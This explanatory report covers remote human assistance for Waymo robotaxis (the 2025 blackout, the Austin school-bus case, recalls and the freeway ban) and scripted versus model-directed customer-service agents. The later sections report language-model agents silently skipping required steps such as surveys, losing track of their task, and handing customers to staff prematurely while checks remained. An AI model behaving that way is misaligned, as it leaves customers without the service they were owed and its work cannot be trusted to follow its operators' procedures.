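Random checks don't require anyone to predict what will change. Suppose a robot makes a mistake in 10 per cent of its unsupervised actions, and a written rule sends a random 5 per cent of those actions to a person for review. On average, the reviewer will catch the first mistake after 200 actions, by which time the robot will have made about 20 mistakes. That may be acceptable for choosing mugs but not for crossing roads. For serious and foreseeable dangers, people can write rules that apply however confident the model is. A ban on metal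 in the microwave would stop the robot from microwaving the bowl, as long as it could detect that the bowl was metal.

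## Driverless taxis that ask remote staff

A robot that asks for help at the right moment still depends on a person answering promptly and correctly. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, to send more questions than its remote staff could handle promptly. In January 2026, a remote worker gave a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, the wrong answer, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

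### A learned driver with a learned check

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the driving software as one large trained model with three main parts:

- A *sensor fusion encoder* combines camera, lidar and radar data and identifies objects, for fast reactions.
- A *vision-language model*, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are clear, this part can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.
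- A *world decoder* uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the vision-language model is too slow to control a car in real time, so it supplies hints while faster parts of the system drive. The full-size model is also too big for a car's computer, so Waymo uses it as a "teacher" to train a smaller "student" model that drives the car.

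A separate onboard validation layer checks every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. It acts as a "hard backstop" if a path would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo considers this layer essential because a network that turns images directly into steering commands can fail in ways nobody can trace. This design resembles NVIDIA's more than the one Tesla has described.

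Waymo's validation layer is not a Simplex monitor, because at least part of it seems to be learned and neither post contains a proof of what it guarantees. Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it draws on reinforcement learning. The layer may also share errors with the model it checks. The world decoder produces some of the signals used in validation, so if the decoder misses a row of cones, both the path and the check could be wrong. Waymo doesn't say how heavily the check relies on those signals.

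People still draw the boundary. Waymo decides which cities, roads and weather its cars may drive in, within the permits that regulators issue.

### What remote staff may do

A car can send a question to a remote worker when its software is uncertain about a situation. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of oddly arranged cones at a construction site, where the car might ask which lane the cones are meant to close. The worker sees live video from the car's cameras, which can be rewound, and a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The worker can also mark a lane as closed, request that the car use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.

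The car drives itself throughout, keeps using its sensors while it waits for a reply, and can reject a suggestion. In one Waymo example, a worker guides a car on a blocked, narrow street to let a truck through. Waymo explains that its cars don't traditionally cross private driveways, and that the worker's guidance helps the car make more room. Remote staff can apparently get a car to depart from some of its usual behavior, as well as give it information.

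Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that on 17 February 2026 about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 cars. Agents aren't supervisors, because they don't watch the cars continuously. An agent becomes a gatekeeper when a car stops and waits for an answer, but the car's software determines when that happens.

Waymo's posts don't explain how the software decides, or give a figure comparable to KnowNo's error limit.

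Some problems can't be solved by answering the car's question. An Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions and emergency crews, and roadside staff can collect a car that won't move. A person at the scene may also have to drive the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who got into a car after about 30 seconds. The officer, in contact with Waymo, then took nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car to a parking garage. That is quick for a single car, but it occupies an officer during an emergency.

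### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says a car may occasionally ask a remote agent to confirm its choice. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

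This time a large part of the fleet encountered dark signals at once. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but the spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. The company doesn't say how many of the 7,000 crossings involved a request, so the figure doesn't show how well the cars handled dark signals without help.

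At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, officials described the consequences. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that:

- More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes.
- People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency crews moved at least two of them.
- At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of which was the substation fire itself.

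Fortune reported that Waymo had hundreds of cars in San Francisco at the time, so the figure of 1,500 may count stoppages rather than separate cars. The more serious finding is that the cars blocked ambulance and fire crews. The surge also slowed the Waymo hotline that emergency crews would use to get a car moved.

### How the backlog grows

A queue calculation shows how a help desk that normally keeps up with requests can fall behind within minutes. Its numbers are illustrative because Waymo hasn't published how long an answer takes or how many requests arrived during the blackout.

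If 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can answer 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute they keep up, apart from short waits when several arrive together. At 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute.

| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0 | None |
| 10 minutes | 600 | About 4.3 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 1,200 | About 8.6 minutes |

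If requests then fell to 100 a minute, the agents would need another 30 minutes to clear the backlog. In practice, the backlog would level off sooner because cars that are already waiting don't send more requests, but by then much of the fleet would be stopped.

A blackout can overwhelm a remote team staffed for the average day. On an ordinary day, one car's trouble with traffic cones is unrelated to another car's trouble across town, so requests arrive fairly evenly. During a blackout, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at the same moment, and stalled cars can then create new problems for the cars behind them.

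The waiting times also assume that agents take requests in the order they arrive. A car blocking an ambulance ten minutes into the surge would wait more than four minutes behind cars that were merely holding up traffic. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, suspected something like this in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, before Waymo had given its explanation. He pointed out that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays much worse than a shortage of staff alone. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have needed to free certain cars first, which is hard to do if the system treats every car as a separate case.

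Philip Koopman told Fortune that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the problems began. Waymo suspended service that evening, then had the cars pull over and return to their depots in waves. Koopman's distinction is fair for how the cars crossed intersections, since they had a reasonable rule for dark signals. But the software also included the rule for asking remote staff for help, which did not account for whether anyone was free to answer.

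Smith also argues that if a car simply pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, when a human driver would not, it hasn't reached a minimal risk condition. The car would then arguably be Level 3 instead of Level 4, because Level 4 systems must handle their own fallback.

### Repairing the rule for asking

Waymo responded mainly by changing when its cars request help from remote staff. It began sending the whole fleet information about regional power outages, so that a car could treat an outage as the likely cause of a dark traffic signal and cross more decisively. At the March hearing, the company also described more training for its emergency hotline staff and a way of ranking problems by urgency.

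In the illustrative queue, the backlog stops growing if any one of these things happens:

- The number of requests falls by 30 per cent, to 140 a minute.
- The number of agents rises from 70 to 100.
- The time per answer falls from 30 seconds to 21.

Cutting requests is the easiest of these repairs and takes effect across the fleet at once. If agents approved nearly every crossing, most requests were unnecessary and the cars lose little safety without them, but if agents stopped even a few cars from pulling out in front of traffic, the repair removes a real protection. Waymo must have records of how often an agent's answer changed what the car was about to do, but its account of the blackout doesn't include that figure.

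SFCTA records that Waymo's representatives declined to tell city supervisors how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, when the company would have more capacity, or what the ratio of remote operators to vehicles was. Waymo had published worldwide figures for the ratio two weeks earlier, but those don't show how many operators were available to San Francisco during the blackout.

In April 2026, California announced rules that let local emergency officials electronically order a company to direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. People outside the company can thus set a boundary while the cars are driving. Such an order would keep more cars from entering the area around a fire, but a car already there and waiting for an agent can't leave until somebody answers or its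 software finds a way out.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The Austin case involved no shortage of staff. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the case from video.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and to remain stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

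The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver then passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The driver behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people. Nobody was hurt.

The human drivers on that street did no better, and the automated car was the only one of the six that the NTSB describes as stopping. The case is important because of how a correct stop turned into a violation. The car's software detected the bus, stopped for it, and sent a sensible question to the remote agent, whose answer supplied the one fact that determined whether the law required the car to stay.

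Waymo stresses that its cars can reject advice. This protects against suggestions that conflict with the car's sensor data, such as a path through a parked van. It protects much less when the car asks a factual question, because the car asks when its own evidence is inconclusive. To overrule the agent, the software would have needed fairly high confidence that the school bus's signals were active, and in that case it would have had little reason to ask. The onboard check against traffic laws has the same limitation, because it can enforce the school-bus law only if its input indicates that the lights are on.

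The NTSB released this preliminary account in March 2026 and had not yet determined the probable cause. The account doesn't explain why the agent answered "No". A slow connection seems unlikely to be the reason, since the stop arms were out both before and after the answer.

Waymo could make such errors rarer by treating the two possible mistakes differently. A wrong "yes" makes a car wait briefly behind a bus, while a wrong "no" sends it past children who may be crossing the road. One option is to require two agents to agree before the car moves. If, for example, each agent misread such a scene once in 100 times and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 times. The real gain would be smaller because both would see the same video. Each question would also take twice the staff time, so if Waymo applied this to every request, the 70 agents in the queue calculation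 could clear only 70 requests a minute. Double-checking makes a backlog more likely, so it makes sense only for the few questions where a mistake could badly hurt someone.

### The earlier school-bus recall

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses before that day for a reason other than an agent's mistake. Waymo explains the reason in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's software has a feature that keeps a car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The new predictions sometimes caused the feature to treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to get out of its way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

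Waymo identified the first such event on 22 September. It began installing a correction on 5 November and finished on 17 November. By then, its cars had received 12 citations that it linked to the fault. The corrected software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over waiting for a bus with flashing lights. In December, the company recalled 3,067 vehicles.

The violations continued, and on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the repair had been adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) gives counts of 19 violations from schools in Austin and six from Atlanta. It also reports Waymo's statement that it had received no school-bus citation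 since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were on holiday for part of that period, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and issues a ticket.

Waymo's repair was sound, but it did not prevent the January incident. The company had fixed the software fault that made its cars set off too early, but the car in Austin did so because a person told it that the signals were off. A broader rule would cover both causes, for example one that keeps the car still until its own sensors show that the stop arms have folded back. Such a rule would sometimes strand a car behind a broken-down bus until someone released it.

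Another recall in November 2026 involved a similar situation. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer directing traffic before something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

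In all of these cases, as in the Cruise crash, the car stopped correctly but then moved again when it should have stayed where it was. Engineers tend to think of stopping as the safe outcome, so the conditions for starting again deserve at least as much scrutiny as the conditions for stopping. For example, an officer's instruction to stop still applies after the officer disappears behind a truck.

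### Freeways and the limits of repeated repairs

In 2025 Waymo's driverless taxis began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and later in Miami and Austin. In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews had closed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
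| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to return on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Waymo updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November |

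The first two rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It attributes the cars' entry into construction zones to a failure to recognise the zones, too much priority on avoiding other hazards, or both. A car that swerves between cones to avoid a slow vehicle pursues one reasonable aim at the expense of another, as did the car that moved off to let a school bus through. Waymo's repair changed the priorities, improved recognition, and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. It also made remote staff better able to help a car that had already entered one, which limits the harm but does not prevent the entry.

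Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, so the 11 entries between 1 October and 9 November amount to about one for every two million miles on all roads. The rate per freeway mile must be higher, but these accounts don't give Waymo's freeway mileage. The company reports no collisions or injuries in the 11 cases.

The entries came in clusters, however, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May, and three each on 5 and 9 November. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a badly marked closure that confuses one is likely to confuse the next, whereas if one human driver misreads it, the next may well read it correctly. A road worker standing in the closed lane could therefore be in danger from several cars in a row.

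On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were running a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while crews clear the road ahead. The Waymo car kept trying to pass, briefly using the shoulder, until an officer swerved in front of it. No sign or cone marks such a closure, and Hogan argues that driving often depends on social signals, such as the patrol cars' weaving, as much as on rules.

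### A boundary drawn from outside

California's DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar the company from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. The restriction became public six days later. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the company's vehicles had repeatedly entered zones where people and equipment were working.

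By the time the ban became public, Waymo had also stopped freeway trips in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas affected. On 19 November the company filed the recalls for closed lanes and hand signals. Rivers reports that the recalls cover 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. The closed-lane recall had no permanent remedy at the end of November, and the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

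Waymo had used a boundary in this way before. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall in May of 3,791 vehicles that might slow down and then drive into standing water. Rivers compares the interim freeway restriction with how the company handled that fault.

A ban on freeways is dependable because a car can obey it using only its map, without having to recognise cones, a closed ramp or the intentions of a patrol car's driver, as the software had failed to do. The ban is also crude, because it rules out every freeway trip that would have gone well, probably the great majority. Passengers who still take a Waymo will travel on surface streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians, so the ban's overall effect on safety is uncertain. The case for the ban is that people working in closed lanes have no say in the risk, and that earlier repairs failed, with three cars entering closed lanes only three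 days after the November update.

The ban and the voluntary pause both keep the cars off freeways, but they differ in who can lift them. Outside California, Waymo can resume whenever its own safety board is satisfied, as it did in June. In California, it must first convince the DMV. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no timetable. Waymo can gather evidence by continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. But the entries are so rare that ordinary test driving will produce few examples, so convincing evidence will probably have to include staged closures and simulation.

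### What companies disclose about remote help

Outsiders know little about how much robotaxis depend on their remote staff. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies 14 questions: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

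Waymo's published figures don't show how often its cars ask remote staff for help. Its fleet averages about 24,000 miles an hour over the week. If 70 agents took 30 seconds per request and never paused, they could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles. The true rate could be anywhere from just below that to one request in thousands of miles. A regulator would want to know the request rate, how it changes in an emergency, how long the slowest answers take, and how often agents are wrong. One agent error is known, from Austin, but nobody outside the company can calculate an error rate without knowing how many questions the cars asked.

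The companies disclosed more about latency, the time a signal takes between the vehicle and the remote worker. Average one-way latency ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. May Mobility gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds and Zoox one of 333, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for staff abroad. About half of its remote staff work overseas, and they hold local driving licences instead of American ones. The Senate report treats both the distance and the licences as risks, and notes that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff abroad.

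Latency matters far more for remote driving than for advice. An extra tenth of a second makes almost no difference to a stopped car that waits half a minute for an answer. But Tesla told the inquiry that its remote operators can drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour, or about 4.5 metres a second. Tesla gave no figures for delays, but if the video took 250 milliseconds to reach the operator, the operator took one second to react, and the command took another 250 milliseconds to return, the car would travel 6.7 metres before it began to brake. A low speed limit is sensible for a driver who sees the road late because it keeps this distance manageable.

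The Austin case gives the senator's argument about licences less support than it might seem to. The report raises the questions of whether the agent held an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. But Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its staff overseas, and this agent worked in Michigan, so moving every agent to the United States would not have prevented the mistake.

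Waymo responds to such criticism by saying that its remote staff advise and do not drive. They answer specific requests, and the car's software "can decide to use or reject" their answers. This accurately describes who steers, and it distinguishes Waymo from a company whose staff can drive a car by remote control, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the result. The agent in Michigan did not drive the car, yet the car waited for the agent's answer and moved after receiving it. The Senate report cites the incident as a reason to doubt the companies' shared assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

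California's new rules partly close the information gap. They set standards for remote operations staff and require broader data reporting, according to Sierra Daily News. If the reports include request rates and waiting times, officials could estimate before a blackout how many cars a company can safely run during one.

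## Customer-service agents with written or model-chosen steps

Like a driverless taxi, a customer-service agent has to decide when to pass a problem to a person. It also has to follow its company's procedures, such as checking who a customer is before changing an account. Designers can build such an agent with a language model in two main ways. In a *scripted* workflow, program code fixes the order of the steps and calls the model in some of them, perhaps to interpret a customer's message. In a *model-directed* workflow, the model gets a goal, some instructions and a list of software tools, and chooses each step.

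Suppose a shop refuses returns after 30 days. In a scripted workflow, code compares the order date with today's date every time, and the model only phrases the reply. This workflow is in effect a state machine with written transition rules, and the learned model works only within each state. In a model-directed workflow, the 30-day rule is a sentence in the model's instructions. The model will usually look up the date, but it can skip that step.

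### Skipped surveys at Vivint

Salesforce, a business-software company, sells Agentforce, a platform for building customer-service agents. In Agentforce's earlier version, according to the company's guide for software architects, the model made every decision as the conversation went along, so the same request could lead to different steps each time. Even a simple exchange needed at least three calls to the model.

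Vivint, an American home-security company, used Agentforce for an agent that handles troubleshooting, payments and appointments. The agent went live with selected customers in June 2025, according to Salesforce. Vivint had instructed it to send a satisfaction survey after every interaction, but it sometimes didn't. The blog Cygnus Alpha reported this second-hand, adding that the omissions produced no error message. It is unclear how often they happened.

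Failing to send a survey does little harm, but sending one requires no judgement, and an agent could also skip an identity check without anyone noticing.

In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. One reason, according to Wallstreetcn's *"Illusions" affect "reliability"!* (2025), is that models began to omit instructions when given more than eight. That number applies to the models of 2025 and is unlikely to be a fixed limit. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* describes another reason, "drift", in which a customer's distracting question makes the agent lose track of its task.

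Salesforce denied that it was backing away from language models. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of its AI business, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that models reason less consistently as processes become more complex, and that 90 per cent consistency is not acceptable in finance or healthcare. A long procedure can easily bring an agent down to that level. An agent that carries out each of ten instructions 99 per cent of the time will complete all ten only about 90 per cent of the time, if its lapses are independent.

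By then Salesforce had already announced a remedy, a new programming language called Agent Script. It was meant to give "more determinism and more control", according to Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (October 2025). The version of Agentforce built around Agent Script became generally available in February 2026.

### A bank transfer in Agent Script

An Agent Script file contains logic instructions, which run as ordinary code, and prompt instructions, which guide the model in plain language. An engine works through the script and calls the model at steps that contain a prompt.

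A script can also hide tools from the model. An engineer attaches a condition to a tool, and while the condition is false, the engine leaves that tool off the list it sends to the model. A permission check refuses a call after the model makes it, whereas hiding a tool removes the option before the model chooses, as the preemptive shield on the water tank did.

Salesforce's guide illustrates this with a bank transfer. Suppose a customer has $1,800 in an account and the bank allows at most $5,000 per transfer (both amounts are invented). The transfer tool appears only when a variable called `validation_passed` is true, and the variable starts as false.

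| Customer's request | What the code does | What the model does | Transfer tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send $6,000 to a relative's account | Finds that the source account is missing | Asks which account to use | Hidden |
| Use the current account | Finds that $6,000 is over the limit | Offers to send $5,000, split the transfer or refer the customer to support | Hidden |
| Send $5,000 | Fetches the balance and calculates a shortfall of $3,200 | Explains the shortfall and offers to send $1,800 | Hidden |
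| Send $1,800 | Passes every check and sets the variable to true | Calls the transfer tool | Available |

The model handles the conversation in each row, while the code applies the bank's rules, so a customer can't persuade the model to send the money early. For the final call, the code also supplies the accounts and the amount from stored variables.

All of this depends on a correct script, and the guide describes several easy mistakes:

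- The engine doesn't hide a tool after the model has used it. Unless the script sets the variable back to false, the model could make the same transfer twice.
- Code in the block that runs before the model's turn runs again after every tool result and every new message. A payment placed there could go out more than once.
- Code in the block that runs after the model's turn doesn't run at all if the agent shows a tool's output directly to the customer.

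The last point contradicts Kharrat and van Leuken, two Salesforce product directors, who write that both blocks always run. They recommend a "sandwich", in which a script identifies the customer at the start and collects a satisfaction score at the end, and the model has more freedom in between. If an engineer put the survey in the closing block and the agent then displayed an appointment confirmation directly, the customer would not get the survey, much as happened at Vivint. Salesforce's guide advises moving such steps to the start of the next part of the script.

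A model also usually selects which part of the script a request belongs to, so a compulsory step applies only once the conversation reaches the part that contains it.

### The argument for putting code in charge

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model should never run a procedure whose structure is already known. One example task is to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. A model that directs itself may fetch the first page twice, miss the fifth or stop early, while a three-line loop in code visits all eight. The model samples each step from a probability distribution, so every step has some risk of error, and the risk accumulates over a long task. A better model reduces the risk per step but doesn't remove it.

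They also point out that a model choosing its own steps has to reread the whole task history at each turn to work out where it is in the task. Code keeps track of the current step, so it can send the model only what that step needs.

In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote the procedure for planning a trip as a program that calls a model for limited subtasks. On a benchmark of trips with budgets and other constraints, 35.56 per cent of the program's plans passed, compared with 18.00 per cent for an earlier system that used several cooperating agents and the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. Constraint violations fell from 275 to 11. A rule such as "don't visit the same restaurant twice" is easy to enforce in code, but a model can fail to follow it.

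Nearly two-thirds of the plans still failed. Part of the gain came from the experts' knowledge of the task, and Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model.

### Computing the next step from past conversations

In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) use an algorithm to compute a script's steps from data, so a person doesn't have to choose them.

Support agents make the same few decisions repeatedly, even though they keep writing new messages. In 1,721 training conversations about faulty phones, the agents wrote more than 18,000 distinct messages. The facts that determined the next step were the kind of problem, whether the agent had fixed it, whether anything was blocking a repair, and which check came next. These facts occurred in only 69 combinations, or *states*, and the last 179 conversations added no new ones.

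The method has four stages:

1. Simple text-matching rules read each past conversation into a sequence of states.
2. The software counts how often each fault occurs and how many customer turns each check takes.
3. An algorithm works out which step in each state has the lowest expected total cost. Formally, it solves a Markov decision process, the model of decisions and outcomes that also underlies reinforcement learning.
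4. In new conversations, a controller carries out these steps with prewritten messages and tool calls. It calls the language model only if the state doesn't settle what to send, for example when a customer asks where to find a setting.

Vatsa and Eiers work through a small example in which a customer can't send picture messages. There are three possible causes, which can occur together, and the agent has eight past cases to learn from.

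| Check | Cases with this fault | Probability | Customer turns | Probability per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the customer abroad with roaming off? | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Is the phone in airplane mode? | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Does the phone use only the old 2G network? | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |

The algorithm orders the checks by probability per turn, so roaming comes first, then airplane mode, then the network setting. A conversation ends when the last fault is gone.

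- Four customers have the network fault, so they need all three checks. They take 4 turns each, or 16 in total.
- Three customers have only the roaming fault and take 1 turn each.
- The remaining customer has the airplane-mode fault but not the network fault, and takes 2 turns.

The total is 16 + 3 + 2 = 21 customer turns. The other five orders take 22 to 30. Swapping the last two checks adds one turn. Leaving roaming until last is worst, because the three customers with only that fault then take 4 turns each instead of 1.

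Ordering by probability per turn is exact when there is one fault to find and approximate when there are several, although it gives the best order here.

### Results with simulated phone customers

The main experiment used the telecom part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer with one or more faults on their phone or account. Vatsa and Eiers tested a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, and a much more capable model from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5, as agents. Each agent ran alone, picking its own steps, and then with the controller. The table shows tasks solved out of 114, with model calls per conversation in brackets.

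| Test set | Qwen alone | Qwen with controller | Opus alone | Opus with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 (17.9) | 94 (4.2) | 111 (15.6) | 114 (0.43) |
| 2 | 31 (18.4) | 102 (4.9) | 111 (17.0) | 113 (0.61) |
| 3 | 33 (20.9) | 109 (1.5) | 110 (16.9) | 112 (0.25) |

On the third set, the controller raised Qwen's success rate from 29 to 96 per cent. Opus already solved 96 per cent without the controller, so it gained mainly in efficiency. The cost per conversation fell from 49 cents to 1.2 cents, and the number of calls fell by about 98 per cent. Customers sent slightly more messages, 31.5 on average instead of 28.2, because the controller asks for one check at a time.

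The controller also ran on the second set without any language model. When it couldn't interpret a reply, it asked what the customer could see on the phone. It solved 90 of the 114 tasks, or 79 per cent.

The computed order contributed little to these results. With Qwen on the second set, the controller solved 102 tasks using the computed order, 103 using the order in the benchmark's troubleshooting guide, and 97 using a random order. The improvement came from making every relevant check and not giving up early.

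Writing the same procedure into Qwen's instructions helped less. A checklist raised its score from 31 to 69, and a checklist with the exact wording of every message raised it to 99. But Qwen still made about 20 calls per conversation, because it had to choose each step again.

How much a controller helps also depends on which model plays the customer. In the table, Qwen played the customers, and the controller raised Qwen's success rate as the agent by 62 percentage points on the full second set. When Opus played the customers on 64 tasks from that set, Qwen solved 45 alone and 63 with the controller, a gain of 28 points. Real customers may be harder to deal with than those played by either model, and their messages will probably vary more.

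Vatsa and Eiers took good precautions against inflating their results. They froze each controller before drawing its test tasks at random, and published their plans before seeing results. They also tested 60 tasks that each included a type of fault missing from the training tasks, with three attempts at each. Qwen alone solved 40 per cent of these tasks on all three attempts, compared with 93 per cent for Qwen with the controller. The controller can find an unfamiliar fault because its list of checks comes from the troubleshooting guide, so the list still includes a check for that fault, near the end. However, all the telecom tasks come from one generator with 19 types of fault, so these results don't show how the controller would perform in a different kind of support work.

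### Handing over to a person too early

Most of Qwen's failures were premature handovers. Without the controller, it failed 81 tasks on the third set, and in 73 of them it passed the customer to a person while there were still useful steps to take. With the controller, it solved 69 of those 73. In one conversation, Qwen fixed the airplane mode and network settings but never asked whether the customer was travelling. It then told the customer it had run out of standard troubleshooting steps.

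An agent that gives up too early wastes staff time, just as a robot does when it asks unnecessary questions. If many agents do this at once, they could create a backlog like the one in San Francisco.

If the model tries to hand over while checks remain and nothing is blocking a repair, the controller follows a written rule: it holds the handover back, lists the missing checks and prompts the model again. It does this at most three times in a conversation, then lets the handover through. An earlier controller designed only to block premature handovers raised Qwen's success rate by 12 percentage points on one set of tasks and 20 on another. A simpler rule, which blocked every handover unless the benchmark's written policy gave a reason for it, did about as well.

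Outside a benchmark, a rule like this needs an exception for customers who ask for a person. Some will be upset or unable to carry out the checks, and making them continue could be worse than handing them over early.

### How a solver differs from a human author

In Agent Script, an engineer decides that the balance check comes before the transfer. In the method of Vatsa and Eiers, people decide what to minimise, such as customer turns or dollars, and the solver computes the order from that objective and the counted probabilities. If a check becomes slower or a fault more common, the software can solve the problem again with the new numbers, whereas a human author would have to notice the change and rethink the script.

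The solver's order is also as easy to inspect as a handwritten one, because an engineer can read the list of checks and the probability and cost behind each position, whereas a trained model has no such list. Vatsa and Eiers fine-tuned Qwen on Opus's successful conversations. The fine-tuned model solved 100 of the 114 tasks in the third set, compared with 109 for Qwen with the controller, and still made more than 17 calls per conversation.

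But people and other software still wrote most of the telecom system. The benchmark's guide supplied the checks and divided them into three stages. The benchmark's written policy supplied fixed procedures, such as taking a payment before restoring a suspended line. A coding agent wrote the text-matching rules and the messages under the researchers' direction. The solver chose only the order of the checks within each stage. In the real telecom data, roaming had the highest probability per turn, but the controller asked about it third because the guide put two other checks in an earlier stage.

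The solver matters more where there is no good guide to follow. On a benchmark of ordering stock under uncertain demand, a controller with no language model scored 0.625, compared with 0.538 for the best published method and 0.445 for the benchmark's own ordering rule. With the controller's better estimates of demand and delivery times, the benchmark's rule scored 0.531. Replacing that rule with the solver's choice of order sizes raised the score to 0.625.

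A computed order is the best one only for the estimates and states used to compute it, so a bad input can make it fail, as happened with Cruise's stopping rule. In training conversations, the text-matching rules correctly classified whether the problem was fixed on 95.7 per cent of turns, and most of their errors marked a failure as a success. After such an error, the controller could say goodbye to a customer whose phone still doesn't work.

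### The case for letting the model choose

Older chatbots followed decision trees, so a customer who said something the tree didn't cover got no useful answer. Kharrat and van Leuken warn against scripting agents until they become "glorified chatbots". A customer planning a holiday may start with the price, the destination or the hotel, and no single order is right. If a company put 500 kinds of IT request in one script, every change of policy might break something elsewhere in it. Kharrat and van Leuken suggest writing fixed procedures for the most important tasks, such as resetting a password, and letting the model choose among them.

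Only the model can come up with a step that nobody listed. Qi and colleagues, who make the strongest case for writing the steps in code, accept that a model-directed agent may be better suited to open-ended research with no known stages.

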